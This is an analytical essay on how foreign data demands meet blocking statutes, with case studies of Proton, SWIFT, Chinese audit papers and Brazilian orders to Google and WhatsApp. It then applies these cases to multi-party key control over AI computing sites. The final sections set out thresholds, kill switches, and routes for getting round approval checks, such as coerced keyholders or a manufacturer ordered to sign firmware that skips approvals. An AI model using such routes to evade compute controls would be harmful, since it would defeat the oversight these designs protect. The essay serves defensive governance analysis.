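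### An email provider that obeys only Swiss orders

Proton's *Transparency report* explains that Article 271 bars the Swiss encrypted email company from sending data directly to foreign authorities, so the company rejects all their requests. It obeys valid Swiss orders, including those made to help foreign police.

The number of Swiss orders to Proton rose from 26 in 2017 to 6,378 in 2023. Proton contested about 21% of them in 2021 but only about 6% in 2023. Sam Bent's *Proton helped the FBI unmask a protester then said they didnt*, a hostile blog post, gives 11,023 orders for 2024 and says that Proton complied with 10,368. These totals combine purely Swiss investigations with foreign ones, so they do not show how often foreign requests succeed.

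One American request became public in March 2026. 404 Media's *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester* describes a court record showing that Proton gave Swiss authorities payment data for an account linked to a protest movement in Atlanta. The Swiss authorities passed the data to the FBI, which used it to identify the person allegedly behind the account. heise online's *Proton* reports that the company cited its duties under Swiss law. The data went through Swiss authorities, as Article 271 intends, but the customer still lost their anonymity.

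In an earlier case, in 2021, Swiss authorities acting on a request from French police ordered Proton to start logging the internet address of a climate activist's account, which Proton did not normally do. This was an action demand made through the official channel, though a modest one, because the action produced evidence and Swiss surveillance law already provided for it. The case shows that a home state can order a keyholder to do something new for another state's benefit, if its own law allows it.

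Swiss courts sometimes limit what Swiss officials can ask. In September 2020 the surveillance office ended an arrangement that had restricted Proton's duties. Proton challenged the decision and won in October 2021, according to JURIST's *Switzerland tech company wins appeal over government surveillance obligations* (2021). The court held that an email service is not a telecommunications provider and so does not have a provider's data retention duties.

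Proton's technical design has protected its customers more reliably than Article 271. The company cannot read the encrypted emails it stores, so neither state can make it hand them over in readable form. In the first half of 2026 it received 47 orders to identify users of its VPN, all approved through the Swiss legal system. It supplied nothing, because the VPN keeps no connection logs (CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users* (2026)). A keyholder cannot copy this fully, because it must be able to use the key. But it can keep the key inside a device that signs approvals and never releases the key, which leaves less to disclose.

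In 2025 Proton announced that it would move most of its servers out of Switzerland because of planned surveillance rules. The company remains Swiss, so Swiss authorities could probably still demand data that it controls abroad.

### SWIFT moves its European records

SWIFT, the Belgian payments network, had moved data for a similar reason long before. It used to keep a full copy of its recent messages in Virginia as a backup for its centre in the Netherlands. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the Virginia centre for large batches of payment records and searched them for signs of terrorist financing.

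Each centre held a full copy of the data, so the arrangement worked like a 1-of-2 threshold. The Treasury needed only the copy in its own country, and no order had to cross a border. An operator who spreads keys across several states but leaves a complete backup in one of them makes the same mistake.

SWIFT treated the subpoenas as binding and did not fight them in court, but it negotiated safeguards. The Treasury agreed to search the records only in terrorism cases, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's representatives could watch them and stop any that looked improper. The central banks that oversee SWIFT knew about the programme, but the European public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law, although it closed the case two years later without finding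 a serious breach.

In 2007 SWIFT's board decided to build a new centre in Switzerland and to keep messages between European customers only there and in the Netherlands. The change took effect at the start of 2010, and the US Treasury lost access to most of those messages.

SWIFT's move is the closest precedent for moving a system to change whose law governs it. It did not settle whether an American court could demand the records, because the Treasury chose to negotiate with the EU rather than test the point. SWIFT still had a centre and staff in Virginia, so a judge might have found that it controlled its European copies, much as the magistrate in the Microsoft case reasoned about emails in Dublin.

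National governments in the EU signed the first agreement on 30 November 2009, a day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. In February 2010 the Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, mainly over privacy. The two sides then negotiated stronger safeguards, the Parliament approved the new text in July, and it took effect on 1 August.

The 2010 agreement still lets the Treasury issue its orders under American law and serve them on SWIFT in the United States. The Treasury must send a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks whether the request is specific, necessary and as narrow as possible. Once Europol confirms this, the order binds SWIFT in the EU as well. The Treasury may not request data on euro payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, and it must delete unused records after five years. An EU representative in Washington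 can block searches.

Europol's confirmation obliges SWIFT to comply, which an ordinary approval clause would not do. Before the agreement, SWIFT could have argued in an American court that European law forbade the transfer. The agreement removed that argument by making the transfer a requirement of European law, and left SWIFT only the remedies that American law gives to anyone who receives such an order.

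The EU gave way because European police wanted the leads that the Treasury found in the data and shared with them, not because a bank faced ruin, as in the Swiss case. A home state may therefore drop its objection because it comes to want what the foreign government wants. For a computing site, that could happen if both governments decided they needed the result of a training run that the keyholders considered dangerous.

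SWIFT also took more than two years to move the records. Relocating a large computing site would take at least as long, so moving would not help an operator who has already received an order.

### Auditors who could not hand over their papers

Working papers are the notes and evidence that an auditor collects to support an opinion on a company's accounts. American law requires foreign auditors of companies listed in New York to produce them on request. In 2009 China's securities regulator, the CSRC, limited foreign access to such papers on national security grounds.

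Between March 2011 and April 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demanded papers on nine Chinese companies it suspected of accounting fraud. The Chinese firms of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that Chinese law prevented them from giving the papers directly to the SEC. The SEC's *Corrected Order on the Basis of Offers of Settlement of Certain Respondents* (2015) describes what followed.

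When Deloitte's Chinese firm registered with the American audit regulator in 2004, it attached a legal opinion on possible conflicts between the two countries' laws. The regulator accepted the registration, which let the firm into the market, but replied that it would still have to obey American demands. In the Interhandel case, the US Supreme Court had worried about companies that deliberately seek out such conflicts. Deloitte's firm had at least disclosed the conflict when it registered, but in January 2014 an administrative judge still found that all four firms had wilfully broken the law.

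By then the SEC had begun to receive the papers. Deloitte gave its files on one client, a maker of solar products, to the CSRC, which passed them to the SEC in November 2013, 32 months after the original request. This concession depended on the Chinese regulator's willingness to act as an intermediary, and was not one the firms had won from the SEC.

The four firms settled in February 2015. Each paid $500,000 and accepted a formal reprimand, and the SEC suspended its case for four years while it watched how they handled new requests. A firm that failed to certify that it had produced the documents would automatically lose the right to do some American audit work for six months. SEC (2015) called the settlement an important milestone in getting documents from China. The settlement left the firms dependent on the CSRC, since they could now lose American business if Chinese officials were slow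 to forward their papers.

### Congress changes the target

The settlement covered investigations of suspected fraud, but China continued to obstruct routine inspections by the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot in 2016, but the PCAOB soon judged the access insufficient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China, Hong Kong determinations* describes how Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the audit papers before American inspectors saw them.

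In 2020 Congress shifted from pressuring the auditors to threatening their clients, through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If China blocked inspections for three years in a row, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the uninspected auditors. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing its work (PCAOB, 2021). Fifteen audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed reports for 191 companies, which were worth about $1.9 trillion altogether.

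The four auditors had paid a total of $2 million in 2015, which was never likely to change Chinese policy. The new law threatened many of China's largest companies with losing access to American investors, even though most of them held no working papers and had no power over the rules. The United States had found that it could bypass the auditors and put pressure on China by threatening its companies.

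That makes it harder to protect a computing site by choosing keyholders in B who have no bank accounts, customers or other interests in A, because A can threaten B's exporters until B's government orders the keyholders to cooperate.

China agreed on 26 August 2022 to terms that PCAOB (2022) described as "complete access", with "no loopholes and no exceptions". The terms let US inspectors choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone involved in an audit.

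The Chinese account was different. *Fact Check*, in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, said the Chinese side would obtain the papers and transfer them. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* quotes the CSRC as saying that Chinese authorities "will take part in and assist in" interviews. Neither government published the text of the agreement. The U.S. and Chinese accounts are compatible only if Chinese officials forwarded everything the inspectors requested.

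To test the deal, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn to examine eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It deliberately chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. PCAOB (2022) reported that Chinese authorities supplied every document on time and unredacted. The PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction that December.

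China may also have protected some of its most sensitive records by taking large state-owned companies off the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks before the agreement, five of them, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave. Leaving would limit future American scrutiny of their audits, although the companies probably also left because their American shares were little traded.

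The Chinese government later dropped a rule that Chinese regulators should lead inspections on its territory. The auditors played little visible part in settling the dispute. They had refused as their government required, and cooperated when its position changed.

### Inspections in 2026

The access led to penalties. The PCAOB published its first reports on Chinese auditors in May 2023 and fined three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million that November, according to its *All International Updates*. In *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, the chair credited the delisting law and said that two of the cases came directly from the first inspections.

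American officials have since become less confident. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether access was "robust". *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes a suspicion that China may be gaming the agreement. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports that this would be one of the board's main concerns.

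Inspections continued that autumn. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watching inspectors work in Shanghai and meeting the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). American inspectors had worked only from Hong Kong during the 2022 test, so their presence in Shanghai suggests that access has widened in at least one respect. However, the visit was arranged with the Chinese government, so it is poor evidence about the files inspectors do not see.

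The agreement also depends on both governments' continued support. China's Data Security Law still lets officials refuse to release data to foreign authorities, and Congress has shortened the delisting deadline from three years to two. If relations broke down, the auditors could be in the same position as in 2011, but with less time before their clients were delisted in the United States.

### What the delays were worth

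On a more favourable reading, the blocks gave the home governments something to bargain with, and the United States did not simply get what it first asked for.

| Dispute | Original demand | Agreement | What the home side gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS's wider client list | About 52,000 accounts, February 2009 | August 2009 | About 4,450 accounts, with Swiss review and a right of appeal |
| SWIFT's European records | Large batches of payment data, from 2001 | June 2010 | Europol checks, a ban on some data and a deletion deadline |
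| Chinese audit papers | Files on nine companies, from March 2011 | August 2022 | More than eleven years, and a Chinese role in transfers and interviews |

The UBS figures support this reading best. The final list covered less than 9% of the accounts in the original demand, and the bank probably could not have won that reduction alone. But the reduction overstates how much secrecy the clients kept. Nearly 15,000 Americans with hidden foreign accounts reported themselves to the tax authorities in 2009, many presumably because they feared that their bank would name them. In 2010 Congress passed a law that pushed foreign banks to report American clients routinely, and in 2013 Switzerland agreed to apply it.

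SWIFT's safeguards are real but were weak at first. In late 2010, Europol's data protection supervisors inspected how it checked the US Treasury's requests and found the written requests too vague to assess properly. Europol had approved them anyway, partly on the basis of information it received orally. An approval body that shares the aims of the state demanding the data may not look very hard for reasons to refuse.

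China mostly gained time in the audit dispute. This helped the government, which wanted to keep company records private, but hurt investors, who could not rely on inspected audits. For a keyholder, the value of delay depends on what A wants. An old audit file is nearly as useful to an investigator a year later, but a developer could lose its lead if a frontier training run were delayed by a year. Even a delay of seven months, which is how long the Treasury could not get SWIFT's European records, might give outside experts time to examine a dangerous run, or give A time to build a site elsewhere.

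Governments can also agree on a partial approval, such as for a smaller training run or one that outside inspectors watch. The keyholders would then have to approve a run under conditions they had not set, unless their own rules let them refuse despite the agreement.

SWIFT had the most influence over its terms. It had obtained the audits, the limits on searches and the right to stop a search before the EU entered the negotiations, and the 2010 agreement kept versions of all three. SWIFT could obtain these because the Treasury wanted regular deliveries and preferred a cooperative supplier. A keyholder has some of the same bargaining power if A will need its approval repeatedly, but much less if A needs the key only once.

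## The American law that kept email from foreign police

American judges have given foreign blocking statutes little weight, but the United States has in effect had one of its own since 1986. The Stored Communications Act, the law behind the dispute over Microsoft's emails in Dublin, bars American providers from giving the content of messages directly to foreign governments. Brazilian police who wanted a suspect's Gmail messages therefore had to ask the American government, even if the crime, the victim and the suspect were all Brazilian. Brazilian judges did not accept this and put pressure on the companies' local offices. Since 2018 the American government has been able to lift the ban for countries it chooses.

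### A privacy law that works as a block

Under Section 2702 of the Act (U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, 2010), companies that offer email or file storage to the public may not "knowingly divulge to any person or entity" the contents of a customer's communications. The Act has exceptions, such as when the sender or recipient consents, but the surveillance law scholars Swire and Daskal explain that none of the original exceptions lets a provider answer a foreign government's order. Only a "governmental entity" can compel disclosure of content, and the Act defines that term as an American federal or state body, so a Brazilian judge, for example, cannot compel disclosure under the Act.

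Congress wanted to protect customers' privacy and does not seem to have had foreign police in mind. In that respect the Act is closer to the GDPR than to the French law of 1968.

The ban covers only content. An American provider may give foreign police a customer's name, internet addresses and login times, because the Act's limits on giving such records to governments apply only to American governments. The Canadian police wanted records of this kind from OVHcloud, so an American company could have supplied them without breaking the Act.

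Foreign police who want content must use mutual legal assistance. The US Justice Department receives the request, and an American prosecutor takes it to a judge. The judge issues a warrant only if the request shows probable cause, the same standard American investigators must meet. Successful requests took ten months on average, according to research cited in *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*.

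A provider that ignores the ban risks a lawsuit from the customer, with damages that start at $1,000. That is a very small deterrent compared with the fines that Brazilian judges imposed. The companies probably had other reasons to resist, since a provider that hands messages to one foreign government will find it harder to refuse the next.

The Act would do little for a keyholder. It might stop an American cloud company from giving a foreign government a customer's stored model weights, because those are the customer's files. It would probably not cover the operator's own key to a computing site, and it does not apply to approving a computation.

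### Google's legal objection

Brazil's internet law of 2014, the *Marco Civil*, applies to foreign companies that serve Brazilians. Courts can fine a company that violates the law up to 10% of its group's Brazilian revenue, or suspend some of its activities, and the company's local office is jointly liable for the fine. InternetLab (2018), a Brazilian research centre, pointed out in a brief to the US Supreme Court that the *Marco Civil* also forbids companies from disclosing private messages without proper legal process. Brazil and the United States had similar rules, but each recognised only its own judges' orders.

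Google faced this conflict during the corruption investigation at Petrobras, the state oil company. A federal court in Paraná ordered it to intercept emails, which means copying new messages as they arrive. A companion American law restricts interception much as the Stored Communications Act restricts stored mail. According to Fox News' *Google fined in Brazil for refusing to intercept emails* (2016), Google insisted it could hand over the messages only if the Brazilian and American governments jointly requested them. It eventually shared the emails, but the court still fined it about $200,000 for its initial refusal.

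Google had the emails or could obtain them, so its objection was to the legal channel used to seek them. The right request from the two governments would have resolved that objection.

### WhatsApp and the arrest in São Paulo

WhatsApp, the messaging service that Facebook bought in 2014, had a different reason for refusing. On 1 March 2016 police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, at his home in São Paulo. A judge in the state of Sergipe wanted WhatsApp messages for a drug trafficking investigation. *Brazil* (2016), a statement by the free speech organisation Article 19, describes how the judge gave Facebook three chances to comply, fined it 50,000 reais (about $13,000) a day and then raised the fine to 1 million reais a day. When Facebook still did not comply, he ordered Dzodan's arrest for obstructing an investigation into organised crime.

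WhatsApp replied that it did not have the messages because it used encryption and did not store them, according to PEN America's *Brazil*. Facebook mainly argued that the service kept messages only until it had delivered them. WhatsApp began introducing end-to-end encryption, which only the users' own devices can undo, in 2014 and finished in April 2016, a month after the arrest. For some users, the lack of storage may therefore have mattered more than the encryption.

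This defence did not depend on American law. Even if Congress had repealed section 2702, WhatsApp would still have had nothing readable to give, and a treaty request would have failed too. A larger fine could not recover messages the company didn't have, though a judge who thought it was being stubborn might expect one to work. Brazilian judges apparently did not believe WhatsApp. One had already shut the service down across Brazil for about 12 hours in December 2015 over similar demands, and others suspended it in May and July 2016.

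An appeal judge freed Dzodan the next day, calling the detention "unlawful coercion" and the decision to imprison him "hurried", according to Naharnet's *Facebook Executive Released in Brazil after WhatsApp Data Access Row*.

Dzodan was a sales executive and presumably could not have opened any WhatsApp conversations. The Brazilian lawyer Atheniense explains in *A prisão do vice-presidente do facebook ameaça a soberania brasileira?* that the judge reached him because Facebook and WhatsApp belonged to the same economic group. Before Facebook took it over, WhatsApp did not have staff around the world. The internet lawyer Marcia Hoffmann told Reuters, in Fortune's *Facebook Exec Jailed in Brazil as Court Seeks WhatsApp Data* (2016), that belonging to a company with people and resources abroad gave foreign governments more leverage.

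The same could happen to a colleague of a keyholder. If a keyholder in California relied on an American ban to refuse a Brazilian order, the ban would not protect colleagues in their firm's São Paulo office from a Brazilian judge. A keyholder who would never give in to a fine might well give in to get a colleague out of jail. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing keyholders whose employers have no staff in the countries most likely to make demands, though few large technology companies would qualify.

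### Brazil's highest court allows direct orders

In November 2017 a federation of Brazilian technology companies filed a case, ADC 51, asking the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, to settle the legal question. The federation argued that Brazilian judges always had to go through diplomatic channels instead of sending demands directly to the platforms, according to Hora do Povo's *ADC 51* (2023). The dispute was mainly about content. Slides filed with the Senado Federal, the upper house of Brazil's congress, list metadata, child abuse cases and imminent threats to life among the matters outside the dispute.

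Federal prosecutors (the Ministério Público Federal) replied in *Memorial para Audiência Pública no STF em 10/02/2020* (2020) that the companies' reading would leave Brazilian courts with only half their jurisdiction. Under that reading, a judge could try a Brazilian for a crime in Brazil but could not order a company that did business there to produce the evidence.

The court ruled on 23 February 2023. It confirmed that the treaty with the United States was constitutional, which hardly anyone had disputed. It also held that in criminal investigations, Brazilian authorities may demand data directly from providers based abroad, even if the data is on foreign servers, as Palhares and Villela (2023) explain in *STF decide a favor de ordens diretas a provedores de aplicação*. The judges were unanimous on direct requests, according to the Brazilian lawyers Hastreiter and Camargo in *Plataforma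 online tem como objetivo reduzir a burocracia para as empresas*.

The US Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument from the French aircraft makers in *Aérospatiale*.

The ruling settled what a Brazilian judge may order but could not change the American limits on what a provider may disclose. Without an agreement between the two governments, a provider that receives a direct order for stored emails must still break one country's law or the other's. The Brazilian court seems to have recognised this, because it also urged Brazil's government and congress to work on new international agreements.

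### How Washington lifts the bar

The CLOUD Act of 2018 added an exception to the ban that lets a provider answer a foreign government's order if that government has an agreement with the United States. Congress acknowledged in its findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, that American law may prohibit disclosures that foreign governments order.

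The attorney general must first certify, with the secretary of state's consent, that the country respects human rights and has strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. The agreement takes effect after 180 days unless Congress rejects it. No court can review the certification, so neither a provider nor its customers can sue to block the choice of country.

Britain signed the first agreement in 2019. A British order qualifies under it only if it meets conditions such as these:

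- It may not target American citizens, permanent residents or companies, or anyone in the United States. For them, Britain must still use the treaty route.
- It must concern a serious crime, which means one with a maximum sentence of at least three years.
- It must identify a particular person, account or device and rest on credible facts.
- A judge or another independent authority must be able to review it.
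- An interception must last for a fixed time, and is allowed only if a less intrusive method could not reasonably get the same information.

A British authority checks each order before it goes to the provider. The provider can raise objections with that authority and then with the US Justice Department, which can decide that the agreement does not apply to the order. The department must also renew its approval of the agreement every five years, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

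Britain has used the agreement heavily. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a paper opposed to a similar agreement for Canada, cites a US Justice Department report of 20,142 British requests to American providers by October 2024, or about 28 a day over two years. Most were for interception. The paper objects that this surveillance has no individual judicial authorisation. That seems overstated, because British interception warrants normally need a judicial commissioner's approval, but the volume of requests shows how much the old ban had been blocking.

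As Swire and Daskal explain, the agreement only removes the prohibition, and any penalty for refusing comes from British law. The agreement does not oblige anyone to comply under American law. A provider that still objects can no longer say its own government forbids disclosure.

The choice of partners means that, oddly, a suspect's privacy depends less on where they live than on whether the United States trusts the government investigating them. Suppose British and Brazilian police are both investigating a Brazilian who lives in São Paulo. If the crime is serious enough, the British can order Google directly to hand over the suspect's emails, while the Brazilians must go through the treaty.

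In return, a partner must remove any blocking law of its own that would stop providers from answering valid American demands. If France joined such an agreement, it would have to relax its 1968 law for those demands, just as the United States would relax its own blocking statute for French ones. Swire and Daskal expect that the agreement would also satisfy Article 48 of the GDPR.

### When the legal bar goes and encryption remains

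Lifting the ban did not help Britain with messages that the provider could not read. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's own devices. The British government secretly ordered Apple to retain the ability to open iCloud accounts, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that a British tribunal confirmed the order's existence on 19 November 2026.

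Under the CLOUD Act, agreements cannot create new duties to decrypt. Daskal (2026) writes in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that Britain still used its agreement to support the demand on Apple. She wants Congress to prohibit this explicitly.

This was an action demand, like the American order in 2016 to weaken the lock on a gunman's iPhone. WhatsApp faced fines and shutdowns for lacking the data, and Apple gave up a security feature in one country. The operator of a computing site could face a similar choice if a state ordered it to replace a design that requires several keyholders with one that a single company can open.

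### Who has an agreement in late 2026

The Justice Department's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists two signed agreements and two sets of talks:

| Partner | Agreement or talks | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Signed October 2019 | In force since October 2022, renewed November 2024 |
| Australia | Signed December 2021 | In force since 2024 |
| Canada | Talks since March 2022 | Stalled by March 2026 |
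| European Union | Talks since 2019, resumed March 2023 | Stalled by March 2026 |

No third agreement had been publicly reported by early December 2026. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* calls the first two, both with close intelligence allies of the United States, relatively easy deals. An agreement with the EU is harder, partly because the CLOUD Act refers to a foreign "government" and lawyers doubt whether the EU as a whole counts as one. Daskal proposes amending the Act so that the EU clearly qualifies.

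Meanwhile the EU has begun to issue its own orders. The law that authorises them, which the head of Microsoft France compared with the CLOUD Act, took effect on 18 August 2026. Judge-Raza (2026) explains in *EU e-Evidence* that an order goes to the provider's establishment or representative in another member state, which normally has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. The maximum fine for disobeying must be at least 2% of the provider's worldwide turnover.

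American law may still forbid the provider from handing over content. The provider can object on that ground, and a court in the issuing member state then decides whether to uphold the order. European judges will therefore have to weigh an American ban much as American judges have weighed the French one.

An American provider with no EU establishment must appoint a representative there if it serves enough Europeans or targets them. Member states must be able to hold that representative jointly liable with the provider. The company therefore has to name someone in advance, whereas a judge in Brazil had to find a local executive to arrest.

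## Spreading the keys to AI compute across blocking statutes

In most disputes so far, a state wanted something that a single company could supply. A computing site can instead require approvals from several keyholders in different countries, each covered by a different blocking statute, so that a state gains little by forcing only one of them. AI researchers have published several plans for sharing control of computing power, but none appears to rely on blocking statutes.

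### Who would hold the keys

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, describes an early version of this idea called "shareable execution control". An AI institute that worries about the risks another might take can trade some control over its own system for similar control over the other's. The simplest such system would not run until several people had entered their passwords. Both institutes share control by choice, with the aim of avoiding races and reckless decisions by a single developer.

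Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI chips that would start a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. These parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Nuclear weapons have similar locks, called permissive action links, that more than one authorised person must open. The paper treats the proposal as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, partly because everyone with a veto would gain enormous power. It covers mistakes, malice and obstruction by the signers, but not the possibility that a court orders one of them to sign.

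Several 2025 papers develop a design called flexHEG, in which a tamper-resistant security processor checks what an AI chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a very large training run could require a time-limited licence from one government or from several together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participants in an agreement have signed them. That paper treats coercion by states as a serious risk. Its main attackers are the participating states, which it expects to tamper with chips, hide data centres or withhold signatures.

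The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress. (AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people.) The project would copy Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that such a venture can benefit both the United States and its allies. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries essential to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half the computing power.

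Each founding government would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders (six, if there are nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. All the founders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Both measures are meant to guard against the United States, as host, taking over the data centres once AGI exists. The plan does not discuss court orders to keyholders. Both measures work only until the founders unlock the weights, because a government that controls the building could then try to copy the weights from the running machines.

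Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led allied project with a computing cluster secure enough to resist state espionage. One option is to send the finished model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country. Each licensee would then have a complete copy, and any member could order the licensee on its territory to hand it over, much as the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records from the copy in Virginia.

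Blocking statutes are probably absent from these plans because most of the keyholders are governments or government-appointed bodies, and a government needs no statute to refuse another government. A private operator who wants keyholders to use their own judgment has a different problem, and solving it requires hardware that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of controlling AI chips and puts multiparty control of training runs, which nobody has prototyped, in the lowest of four feasibility categories.

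### How many keys a state needs

In a *k*-of-*n* arrangement, let *a* be the number of keys that state A can command. A alone can authorise a run if *a* is at least *k*. A alone can veto a run if *a* is at least *n* − *k* + 1, because the remaining *n* − *a* keyholders are then too few to reach the threshold.

The number of keys needed to authorise and the number needed to veto add up to *n* + 1. With five keys, raising the threshold from three to four means that A needs four keys instead of three to force a run, but only two instead of three to prevent one. To protect against both, an operator must give every state fewer than half the keys. If the most keys any state has is *m*, the threshold must be at least *m* + 1 so that no state can force a run alone, and at most *n* − *m* so that none can prevent one alone. Both are possible only if *n* is at least 2*m* + 1.

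Suppose a site has five keys and needs three of them to authorise a run, with two keyholders in state A, two in state B and one in state C. No state can authorise a run alone, or veto one alone, because a veto requires withholding three keys. Any two states acting together can do either, since they have at least three keys between them.

A kill switch can have a different threshold from a training run. If each of the nine founding governments in Forethought's plan can use the switch alone, a state that wants to stop the project has to persuade only one of them, and the other eight cannot prevent the shutdown. The founders may want this if they fear a takeover more than an unnecessary shutdown.

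Ansari also lists as an open question what the system should do when a keyholder does not answer. If silence counts as refusal, A can veto a run by cutting keyholders off from the network, and if it counts as consent after a week, A can authorise a run the same way. Counting silence as refusal seems safer when keyholders are deciding whether to start a dangerous run. But at a site that needs regular licence renewals, it lets A shut the machines down by keeping enough keyholders from answering.

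### A keyholder within reach of two states

Counting keys by country understates A's reach if A can put pressure on keyholders who live elsewhere. Suppose one of the two keyholders in B works for a subsidiary of a company based in A. A's court can order the parent company to make its subsidiary approve the run, and the subsidiary can threaten to dismiss the employee. A can then reach three keys, enough to authorise a run or to veto one.

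B can still reach two keys and C one. The three states' totals add up to six, although only five keys exist, because A and B can both reach the employee's key. If A orders the employee to approve and B's statute forbids it, the result depends on whose threat the employee and the employer fear more. A can use this key more reliably to block an authorisation than to secure one, because B would find it hard to punish the employee for staying silent.

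An operator should check each keyholder's nationality, employer, parent company, bank and family as well as their address, and count the key as A's if any of these gives A serious leverage. In this example A then has three keys, so the site needs at least seven in total. With two more keyholders outside A's reach and a threshold of four, A could neither authorise nor veto a run alone.

The chip manufacturer may be the most dangerous overlap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that consumer devices normally accept new firmware, their built-in software, if the manufacturer has signed it. If AI chips work the same way and the manufacturer is in A, a court there could order it to sign a version that doesn't check for approvals, and A would not need any of the five keyholders. This would be an action demand like the one Apple faced in 2016 over the gunman's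 iPhone.

The paper proposes requiring several parties to sign updates, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and perhaps a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. An update that can remove the approval check should need at least as many signatures as a training run, or A will attack the update process instead.

### Independent keyholders or governments?

A blocking statute can also reduce the number of independent decision-makers. If B's government controls what both keyholders in B may do, A has to win over one government instead of two individuals.

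Suppose the keys are again split two, two and one, and A controls its own two but has no links to the other three keyholders. Assume that each decision-maker outside A has an independent 20% chance of yielding to A. The 20% is illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate it.

With a threshold of three, A needs one more key. The probability that three independent keyholders all refuse is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so A succeeds 48.8% of the time. If the governments of B and C decide instead, the probability that both refuse is 0.8², or 64%, so A succeeds 36% of the time.

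With a threshold of four, A needs two more keys. The chance that exactly two of the three independent keyholders yield is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance that all three yield is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so A succeeds 10.4% of the time. If governments decide instead, A succeeds whenever B yields, which is 20% of the time, because B brings two keys and C brings only one.

| Threshold | A's chance of forcing a run against independent keyholders | A's chance against governments | Can A veto alone? |
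|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 48.8% | 36% | No |
| 4 of 5 | 10.4% | 20% | Yes, with its two keys |
| 5 of 5 | 0.8% | 4% | Yes, with either key |

Government control helps at a threshold of three because A has fewer chances to find someone who will yield, but it hurts at a threshold of four because B can hand over two keys with a single decision. An operator who trusts independent keyholders would prefer four, but at that threshold A can stop any run alone. The choice depends on whether the operator is more worried about a forced run or a forced halt.

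Governments and individuals also probably yield at different rates. At the threshold of three, governments are safer unless their chance of yielding exceeds about 28%, but at four, they are safer only if it is below about 10%. A statute that helped individuals refuse without letting a minister decide for them, as Quebec's does for business records, would be better still. If it halved each keyholder's chance of yielding from 20% to 10%, A's chance of success would fall to 27.1% at the threshold of three and 2.8% at four.

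The keyholders also may not decide independently. A could threaten all three with the same sanctions, and if they always yielded together or held out together, A would succeed 20% of the time at either threshold.

With a threshold of three, adding countries works better than any of these adjustments. Suppose five states hold one key each, so that state A needs two of the other four keys. If each of those four independently has a 20% chance of yielding, the chance that none yields is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the chance that exactly one yields is also about 41%. A therefore succeeds only about 18% of the time. This arrangement also prevents any single state from vetoing a run.

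Overlapping reach can undo this protection. If one of B's keyholders works for the subsidiary and does what A wants, A needs no one else to meet a threshold of three. At a threshold of four, A's chance of succeeding against the independent keyholders rises from 10.4% to 36%, because only one of the remaining two has to yield.

### A law that covers approvals

These figures assume that a blocking statute applies to the order, but most such statutes, including GDPR Article 48 and Article 32 of the Data Act, do not cover approvals.

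The best reply is a new law, and the vitamin C case suggests writing it as a general rule about training runs. B could make it an offence for any keyholder to approve a large run before completing a safety review, no matter who asked.

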